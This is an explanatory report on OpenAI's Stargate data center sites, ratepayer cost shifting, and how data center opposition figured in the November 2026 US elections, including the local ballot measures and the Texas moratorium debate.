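# The Democratic backlash against OpenAI's data center expansion, November 2026

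## What OpenAI is building and how data centers affect their neighbors

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, runs its products from data centers, buildings full of computers that can draw as much electricity as a city. In 2026 their spread became an election issue in the United States. On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and many of the winners had campaigned for tighter control of data centers. On November 5 OpenAI published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which set out commitments to the communities that will host its future sites and rules it would like governments to set for all developers. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) noted that the company had begun calling the sites "compute campuses". Within days its finance chief said that building would continue,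 while its leaders reportedly discussed lowering their expectations for 2027 capacity. Another supply contract, for 457 megawatts, followed on November 16, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

### Why OpenAI wants more capacity

An AI model needs computing power for training, when thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce it, and again every time someone uses it. OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained its GPT-5.5 model in Abilene, Texas. The company also argued there that more computing power yields better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more data centers.

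The company's figures give that account some support. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), which drew on a blog post by Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer. But the figures don't show which increase drove the other, since both would also rise if the company rented more computers because it had more customers.

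The industry measures data centers in units of power because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would supply roughly 750,000 US homes, and executives put the cost of that much computing capacity at around $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025).

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building these sites with partners, mainly the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners first planned it as a new company that would invest $500 billion. By September 2025, OpenAI's executives were using the name for almost all of its chip and data center work, including projects that predated Stargate's announcement, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up 500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025) reported. Totals for "Stargate capacity" can therefore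 cover different sets of projects.

OpenAI's original goal, from January 2025, was to secure 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. In April 2026 it said it had already passed that goal and had added more than 3 GW in 90 days. The total counts contracts, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, and most of the capacity was not yet operating. The same article reported that OpenAI had turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a British project over energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one. OpenAI's longer-range target that month was 30 GW worldwide by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*.

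### The sites

The best outside count is *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts the total planned capacity of seven US sites at more than 9 GW, close to New York City's peak demand. OpenAI has since announced two much larger projects, in Ohio and Georgia, with more planned capacity together than the original seven.

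Totals of this kind mix two measures. IT power is what the computers draw, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher. The Milam County site in Texas, for example, is 1.2 GW measured by facility power, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts its IT power at 857 MW. The sizes below are facility power except in Pike County, where OpenAI gave IT power, and Effingham County, where the figure is the electricity OpenAI has contracted to buy.

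| Site | Planned size | Developer or operator | Owner of the chips | Power supply | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Oracle | On-site gas and the grid | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy | SoftBank | Mostly SB Energy's own new plants and storage | Under construction |
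| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | On-site gas | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage | Oracle | Grid | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital | Oracle | DTE Energy | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably the grid | Some land cleared by April 2026 |
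| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW (IT) | SB Energy | Not named in OpenAI's announcement | AEP first, then new power plants | First 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW | OpenAI | Open | Georgia Power | First power due in 2028 |

Only one of the nine sites, Abilene, is known to be running. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the whole site at 824 MW as of November 1, but it infers that the last two buildings are finished from how long the earlier ones took. At that size, Abilene is the third-largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of by IT power, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Six more sites, totaling a little over 8 GW of facility power, were under construction in April, although satellite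 images showed no large-scale building work at Lordstown. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the New Mexico site would be finished in late 2028.

OpenAI also rents capacity from cloud companies at sites outside the table, which is how it could have had 1.9 GW in 2025, when Abilene had barely opened. Under the November 16 contract, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD's chips, will serve OpenAI from several US locations starting in the first half of 2027. Dina reported that neither company has named the locations, so people who live beside one could not learn from the announcement that OpenAI is the customer.

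### Who owns what

"OpenAI's data center" is an imprecise phrase, because one company can put up a site's buildings, another can own the chips inside, and a third can use them. OpenAI is only the user at the original seven sites. In Shackelford County, for instance, Vantage builds and OpenAI leases. *OpenAI Stargate*, from the industry directory Baxtel, states that OpenAI does not own the building.

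The Pike County project follows the same pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus there that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

The Effingham County project is the first data center where OpenAI itself leads the design and development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). But OpenAI wrote in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that it still had to work out the financing and the operating model.

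Who owns and operates a data center determines whose promises matter to its neighbors. OpenAI's November commitments, which it named the National Community Compact, cover future sites that OpenAI owns and operates. Under that wording, Effingham County is the only one of the nine sites that might qualify. At the others, another company usually signs the power contract, runs the cooling fans and answers to the county. OpenAI can influence that company as a customer but can't simply give it orders.

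### How a large site gets its electricity

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, specifying how many megawatts it wants and when. The utility then studies whether its lines, substations and power plants could carry the extra load when the grid is under the most strain, typically on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. In most of the country, a regional grid operator also takes part. If the system falls short, the utility lists the upgrades needed and their price. The developer and the utility then negotiate a contract that sets the charges and, in many states, needs a regulator's approval. Construction starts only after that, and the power arrives in stages.

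The stages matter because the first tenth of a project can look cheap and easy to a utility even if the rest is not. In Pike County, for example, the first 800 MW will come largely over equipment that the utility AEP already has, OpenAI said, while everything after that requires new power plants and transmission lines.

Grid upgrades can take years, so some developers generate their own power. According to Epoch AI, at least three of the seven original sites use on-site gas plants for this reason, which makes the facilities more expensive. A site that never connects to the grid can't shift grid costs to anyone else, but it does expose its neighbors to engines and exhaust.

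### Who pays, and how costs shift

A developer normally pays for the equipment that serves it alone, such as its own substation. But when a utility strengthens a transmission line that many customers use, it usually recovers the money over decades from its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its bills, under a formula that regulators approve. Utilities recover the cost of power plants they own in a similar way. Where a utility buys power on a market instead, a big new buyer can raise the price for everybody, even if that buyer pays its own bill in full.

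Cost shifting means that other ratepayers pay grid costs that a large new customer caused. It can happen because the formula spreads the cost of an upgrade too widely, because the market price rises, or because the customer uses less power than it said it would or never connects.

A hypothetical example shows how much a canceled data center could add to other customers' bills. Suppose a utility with 2 million other ratepayers spends $100 million a year on upgrades built for a data center. If the data center pays $60 million a year, the other ratepayers cover the remaining $40 million, or $20 each. If the developer cancels after the upgrades are built, they still have to be paid for, and the other ratepayers cover the full $100 million, or $50 each.

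A minimum payment deals with this. The data center signs a contract to pay $60 million a year for, say, 15 years, however little power it uses, so the charge to everyone else stays at $20. That works only as long as the company exists, so utilities also ask for a financial guarantee, such as a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a pledge from a richer parent company. In this example, $600 million in security would cover ten years of missed payments. Neither measure removes the original $20 charge, since that would take a minimum payment of the full $100 million. A 15-year contract also leaves the last 25 years of the lines' 40-year life without guaranteed payments, which is a weakness if AI demand turns out to be temporary.

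Regulators have begun to write such terms into general rules. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new large data centers on AEP Ohio's system to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

A guarantee can also protect a data center's developer rather than ratepayers. In Pike County, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, with up to $105 billion at stake if SB Energy has to sell the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This helps ratepayers only insofar as it keeps SB Energy solvent and paying for the $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines it plans to build.

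In January 2026, OpenAI pledged in *Stargate Community* to pay its own way on energy. The value of such a pledge probably depends on the size of the minimum payment, how long the commitment lasts, and who guarantees it.

### Have data centers raised household bills?

In one large region, very probably yes. Across the country as a whole, the evidence up to 2024 points the other way.

The region's grid, PJM, serves about 67 million people in an area that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Ohio. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction, which covered a single year. By January 2026, the firm put the total for three successive auctions at around $23 billion. Ramesh,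 a journalist at the *American Bazaar*, described the effect as billions in capacity costs that Mid-Atlantic consumers ultimately pay.

This is the strongest evidence of harm, but it has limits. Part of the extra cost comes from data centers that were only forecast, some of which may never open. Businesses, including data centers, pay a good share of the total. The total also covers the whole industry. OpenAI's two Ohio sites weren't drawing power when the firm did its first calculation, and OpenAI had not yet announced the larger one.

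A large new customer can also lower other customers' bills, because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Poles, wires and existing plants cost about the same however much electricity customers use, so a new customer can take on part of that cost. In the example above, a data center that paid $130 million a year would cover its own $100 million of upgrades and put $30 million toward other costs, saving each of the other ratepayers $15. In 2025, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average retail prices had tended to fall relative to other states where demand for electricity had grown most. Where bills rose, the increases had more to do with spending on local wires, wildfire costs and the price of natural gas.

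The two findings can both be right. The state comparison counts every kind of new demand and covers years when many grids had spare capacity, while the PJM auctions took place after supply had become tight. A data center helps cover fixed costs when it uses spare capacity, but raises those costs when it forces a utility or a market to find new plants quickly. Expected growth makes such increases more likely than they used to be. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expects them to use 6.7 to 12% by 2028, according to figures compiled by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. OpenAI (2025) argued in a policy paper that modernizing the grid at the pace AI requires would lower costs for households, but that forecast depends heavily on who pays for the investment.

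Curtailment, a cut in the power a customer draws when supply is short, is one way to get the benefit without the strain. If a data center uses less power during the few worst hours of the year, the utility needs fewer new plants to serve it. OpenAI says the Effingham County site will reduce its consumption before shortages affect residential customers.

### Water, noise, taxes and secrecy

Neighbors object to more than their bills. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI lists both results. Both surveys asked about data centers in general, so they don't measure opinion of OpenAI in particular.

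Water use is probably the problem that newer data center designs address best. Older cooling systems evaporate water and need constant refills. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water through sealed pipes, and at least six of the original seven Stargate sites use them, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI says the first fill at Abilene takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, and that annual use afterward is similar to that of a medium-sized office building. These company figures cover only cooling and exclude any water the power plants consume. Closed loops also use more electricity than evaporative cooling, so saving water this way increases the demand for power.

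The companies have given noise less attention. Cooling fans hum day and night, and backup generators add noise when operators test them. Gas plants at some sites add more. Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter* that Texas has permitted 620 gas engines for Shackelford County. How much neighbors hear depends on distance, walls and any local noise ordinance.

OpenAI expects to become the largest taxpayer in Effingham County, and the revenue could quickly make a noticeable difference to a rural school district. But many states exempt servers from sales tax, and many counties reduce property taxes to attract a project, so the headline value of a site is a poor guide to how much tax revenue the public receives. In Pike County, OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years but only 2,500 long-term ones.

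Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal details such as the customer's name. Secrecy helps the companies because land prices jump once sellers know who is buying. But it also means residents may not hear of a project until after the main decisions are made, which seems to anger people of both parties about equally. In *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called the lack of transparency in Effingham County and elsewhere "unacceptable" and said that citizens "on both sides of the aisle" shared the concern. He was standing next to an OpenAI site, but he called for a halt to every company's data centers.

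### Who decides what

No single office in the United States can approve or stop a data center outright. Local governments control land use, so a county or township can refuse to rezone farmland, set noise limits or ban data centers, as Lordstown has done for future ones. This power is weaker where the land is already zoned industrial, as in Effingham County, and weaker still in Texas, where counties have almost no zoning authority.

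State utility commissions decide most questions of cost shifting. They rule on the rates that utilities charge and, in many states, on individual power contracts with very large customers. A developer that generates all its own power largely avoids their review.

It can't avoid the state's environmental agency, which issues permits for gas engines, turbines and backup generators. In Texas this is the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). Such an agency checks whether emissions stay within legal limits. It isn't normally responsible for judging whether the county wants the project or can spare the electricity.

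State legislatures write the rules that all these bodies apply. They can end tax exemptions, tell a utility commission to create a separate rate for data centers, or pass a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals or construction. Governors can sometimes act alone. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order aimed at a one-year moratorium on new data centers by large technology companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). A moratorium's effect depends on which permits it covers. A pause on new air permits, for example, doesn't affect a site that already has one.

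Congress has the least direct control over individual sites, because federal law leaves zoning and retail electricity rates to the states. But Congress writes the tax code and sets the powers of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets such as PJM's and the transmission lines that cross state borders. Most of Texas is outside the commission's reach because the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs is largely separate from its neighbors. The federal government is also a landlord in Pike County, where part of the campus will stand on the grounds of a former uranium plant that the Department of Energy still controls.

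## The November 2026 elections and the votes on data centers

Democrats won control of the Senate and the House on November 3, and the governorships of several states where OpenAI's partners are building. The live count in ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) had Democrats ahead 54 to 44 in the Senate on November 5, a gain of seven seats, with Alaska and Mississippi too close to call. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted 50% to 45%. James Talarico won in Texas 55% to 43%, and Jon Ossoff kept his seat in Georgia 59% to 41%.

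The governorships probably matter more to OpenAI's sites than the seats in Congress, since states have more say over the sites. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Wisconsin, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) listed the Democrat David Crowley as the projected winner. Seven of OpenAI's nine sites are in these four states.

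Democrats had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats by the afternoon of November 5, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. They took the Texas House, the Michigan House and both chambers in Wisconsin. Republicans kept the Texas Senate, so a data center bill in Texas will still need Republican votes.

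### The 41 local measures

Few Americans voted directly on data centers. Those who did took part in 41 local votes across ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The table uses Bonatesta's categories.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
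| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
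| Advisory statement in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
| Data centers as a permitted land use | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, and the rest vary considerably in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans. Bonatesta counted three, probably by treating bans with narrow exceptions as partial. Four other Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW. That limit would still keep out anything resembling an OpenAI site, since Abilene's planned capacity is 1.2 GW, 48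 times as much.

The Janesville measure grew out of a dispute over a city-owned site where General Motors built cars until 2008. A developer, Viridian Partners, had proposed an 800 MW campus of 11 buildings there at a cost of about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). The city must now hold a referendum before it sells or leases the site, or approves a plan for it, if the project would cost more than $450 million. At Viridian's price per megawatt, the rule applies to any project above roughly 45 MW. If voters reject a proposal, the next one needs a new referendum.

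Grove City's rule is broader because it covers the whole city and every kind of development. A project needs voter approval if it would exceed any one of three limits: 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A data center with closed-loop cooling might stay under the water limit, but no large one could stay under 20 MW.

Wilmington residents petitioned to overturn the rezoning of four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. They submitted 1,529 signatures in March and needed 1,122 valid ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Each parcel was a separate question on the November ballot, so the project accounts for four of the 41 results.

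The exception was Harwood, where voters rejected a proposal to require additional review of certain developments, including data centers. Their vote against a new procedure is weak evidence that they wanted a data center.

The vote most closely connected to OpenAI took place earlier in the year in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is building a Stargate site. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66% to 34%) to require a referendum before the city creates any tax incremental district worth or costing more than $10 million. In such a district, a city pays for roads and pipes up front and recovers the money from the extra property tax from new buildings. The measure gave residents a veto over one of the main subsidies a city can offer the next developer, but it didn't ban data centers or stop the one under construction.

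### How far the local results generalize

Voters backed restrictions by a wide margin, but in a small and unusual set of places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, counted 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. They wrote for More Perfect Union, an advocacy group that favors such restrictions and counts 47 measures rather than 41. Even that total is less than 3% of the votes that the two main candidates received in the Texas Senate race. The number of voters is smaller still, because one person in Wilmington could cast four of the counted votes.

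These communities were also self-selected, since data centers usually reach a local ballot because residents have organized against one proposed nearby. Ohio had 21 of the measures, more than half of the total. None of the measures were in Texas, Georgia, Michigan or New Mexico, where OpenAI has six of its nine sites.

Not every measure came from opponents. Boulder City's government asked voters whether to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley, and they said no. Seven communities voted on statements of support, and all seven rejected them. If the results reflected only petitioners' work, some of these measures should have passed.

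Polls are a better guide to opinion beyond those towns. In October, 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, Trapnell reported. Nationally, 65% of adults opposed construction in their own community in an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, who described it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put the figure at 57%. The pollsters used different samples, so the lower number doesn't show that opposition has fallen. Together, the polls show that most Americans don't want a data center near them, but it is much harder to tell whether that changed how they voted for Congress or governor.

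### Did data centers decide the election?

The most cited evidence that data centers influenced votes comes from NBC News' exit poll. *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in how they voted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described the same question as about "AI data centers". The difference matters because a voter worried about losing a job to AI could say yes to the first version and no to the second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. The two networks' findings may not be independent, since American networks usually share their exit polling.

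Other polls seem to contradict this. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both sets of numbers can be accurate because they come from different questions. A voter can call five issues "major" but can pick only one as the most important. The first kind of question tends to exaggerate an issue's influence, since people rarely tell a pollster that a topic in the news means little to them. The second kind hides an issue that ranks second or third for many people. It also separates data centers from the cost of living, although many voters seem to connect the two. Christian Britschgi argued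 in Reason that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centers and that a plurality in the October poll named living costs as their top concern. Some of the anger about data centers is therefore probably counted in the answers about prices, but nobody has measured how much.

*Newsweek* looked instead at who lost. Before the election, it had rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on voting records and public statements. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters, and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose.

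That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. *Newsweek* didn't report how many boosters won, so readers can't tell whether boosters lost more often. If 85% of all House Republicans had booster scores, then 15 of them picked at random would include about 13 boosters, the same number *Newsweek* found. Several of the 13, such as Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, also held competitive seats that a national swing would have put at risk anyway. The scores covered AI policy as a whole, with data centers as one of five areas.

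The finding is weaker for the Senate. *Newsweek* wrote that two of five defeated Republican incumbents, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The higher figure seems to include Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article singled out for the $4.5 million in AI money behind her campaign rather than for her score. The analysis also appeared on November 4, before the counting was over.

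A simpler explanation for the Republican losses is that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). In the Ohio Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, who also led heavily among those who rated the economy badly. Many voters must belong to both groups, which makes the causes hard to separate.

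The advertising results point mildly the other way. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, by Newsweek's count. Yet Democrats who focused their ads on data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cited. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have used the message most where they expected a close race. Neither explanation, even if true, is evidence that the ads won votes.

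NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show that the issue won votes. The Massachusetts researchers more cautiously suggested that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the losses, which seems about right. Data centers gave Democrats a concrete example for a campaign about high prices and corporate influence, but Democrats might have won most of the same races without it.

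### How partisan is the opposition?

Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans are, but majorities of both oppose having one nearby. In the Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed construction in their communities. CBS News also found on election day that most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue evidently didn't persuade them to switch parties.

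The gap between the parties has probably grown. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more negative and more polarized over six months. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported that opposition to nearby development had risen across the spectrum since January, including among Republicans.

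The local votes crossed party lines more clearly. Heavily Republican Adams County, Ohio, and Democratic-leaning Janesville both chose restrictions. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the *Newsweek* webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that passed restrictions. Roll Call's *The data centers are coming. Is Congress ready?* (2026) reported that residents of a heavily Republican district in West Virginia put up yard signs against a project planned for the land between two small tourist towns.

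The parties differ far more in Washington than in Adams County. On *Newsweek*'s scale, congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, and this was the only one of the five areas where party predicted a member's position. President Trump wrote in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Republican candidates had to campaign with a president whose position most Republican voters rejected, at least for their own neighborhoods.

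Some tried to move away from it. Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill failed, and Husted lost his race. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advises a group that recruits Democratic candidates. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

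Democrats aren't united either. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, made the same shift as Abbott, Mamo said, and won another term. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to the policy firm MultiState. Three Maine communities then adopted their own in November. Mamo warned against reading the local votes as a national mandate, Mills reported. He said that parts of the country want economic development and that a ban on building would be a mistake. Governors may need the construction jobs or tax revenue, while residents near a data center have to live with the noise from its fans.

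### Data centers in general, or OpenAI?

The winners' best-known campaign messages were about data centers but did not mention OpenAI or Stargate. In one ad, Brown told voters that one of the world's largest data centers was going up in Wood County because Husted had given $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Brown named no company in the ad, and Wood County isn't one of OpenAI's locations. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Graham as "Data Center Darline" and tied her to Trump's support for the industry. Hinojosa promised a moratorium on new data centers, regardless of who uses them. Senator Warnock visited OpenAI's Georgia site, but he was not on the ballot.

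A candidate who wants to talk about electricity bills gains little by naming a data center's tenant, and residents often don't know who the tenant is. In focus groups, Buchanan heard people describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. OpenAI's promises can't do much about these complaints, which apply equally to sites that serve Google or Meta.

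OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political network that announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025 and supported candidates in both parties. His support gave critics of the industry's influence a reason to mention OpenAI, but the network focused more on AI regulation than on any particular data center.

### The market fall of November 5

The US stock market lost about $2.5 trillion in value on Thursday, November 5. Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that the Democratic victory would slow data center construction, and reported that investors were weighing the effects on chip, cloud and networking companies. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 trillion would pay for 50 GW of computing capacity, well above OpenAI's worldwide target for 2030. OpenAI is privately held, so the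 loss fell on shareholders of other companies, including its suppliers.

The explanation is plausible, since companies that sell data center equipment lose business if fewer data centers open. But the timing allows for other causes. News organizations had projected Democratic control of the Senate by Wednesday morning, so investors had a full trading day to react before Thursday's fall. They may have needed that day to work out what the result meant for construction, or they may have been responding to the prospect of stricter AI regulation or higher corporate taxes, which would reduce profits even if every planned site opened on time.

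High prices may have made the fall worse, because when investors already suspect that AI companies are overpriced, modest bad news can set off a large sale. On the same Thursday, Reuters reported that prospective investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, wanted a lower valuation before they would commit to its share offering, and that some considered the $1.5 trillion under discussion to be at the high end. The market's fall was one source of their doubts, so their reluctance wasn't an entirely separate cause. Google announced that day that it would spend $17 billion on its first data center in Wyoming.

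## Texas: the governor-elect's promised moratorium

OpenAI has more capacity under construction in Texas than in any other state, and Texans have just elected a governor who promised to halt data center approvals. Texas is due to get a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned for the United States, according to a CNN estimate that Bickerton cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). Only Virginia has more data centers in operation.

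OpenAI's three Texas sites would draw 4.4 GW between them, a little under half the planned total for the seven original Stargate sites.

### What OpenAI already has there

The Abilene site is already running and is nearly or entirely finished, though an aerial photograph from August 26 showed parts of it still under construction.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that the Milam County site, which SB Energy is building near Burlington, was due for completion later in 2026. The Shackelford County site, the largest of the three, was still under construction in April but already has a permit for its gas engines.

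OpenAI's rented cloud capacity may give it further exposure in Texas, but outsiders can't measure how much.

### Why Abbott turned against data centers

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost to Gina Hinojosa on November 3, had spent years attracting data centers to Texas. In 2015 he signed House Bill 2712, which exempted large data centers from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years (Mesa, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, 2026). In November 2025, at an event where Google announced a $40 billion investment, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

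Many of the projects were in areas where his own voters lived. The Tribune counted at least 82 data centers, nearly 60% of those planned or under construction, in state House districts that had voted for Trump.

The University of Texas polled 1,200 registered voters between August 5 and 13 and found that 57% opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one. Bickerton reported that 41% were strongly opposed and 10% strongly in favor. Abbott led Hinojosa in the same poll, so some Texans who disliked data centers must have planned to vote for him.

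In an October University of Houston poll, 79% of likely voters wanted limits on the number of data centers in the state (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*). Favoring a limit is a weaker form of opposition, since a person can do so and still accept a data center nearby.

Abbott began in June by telling ERCOT and its regulator, the Public Utility Commission (PUC), to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them. He also recommended closed-loop cooling, annual reports and an end to the sales tax exemption, which the state comptroller's office expects to cost Texas $3.2 billion, according to The Real Deal (2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that the industry already did most of this and was comfortable with the proposed rules.

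The reply from Abbott's regulators may matter more for his successor. On July 17, PUC chair Thomas Gleeson listed what the agencies had done so far and asked the legislature for more authority over the industry (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Until the law changes, the PUC will have no more power under Hinojosa than it had under Abbott.

### The August pause on grid connections

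Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* that on August 3 Abbott stopped new data centers from joining the grid until regulators had reviewed their energy and water use. The review also covered tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighborhoods. By then ERCOT was tracking requests to connect more than 400 GW of data center projects. That is several times the most power Texans have ever used at once, so most of those projects will probably never open.

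The pause could delay about 300 large data centers but left many other projects uncovered, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). For example, a site that generates all its own power doesn't need a grid connection. Critics wanted Abbott to call legislators back to Austin to pass state laws instead, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026).

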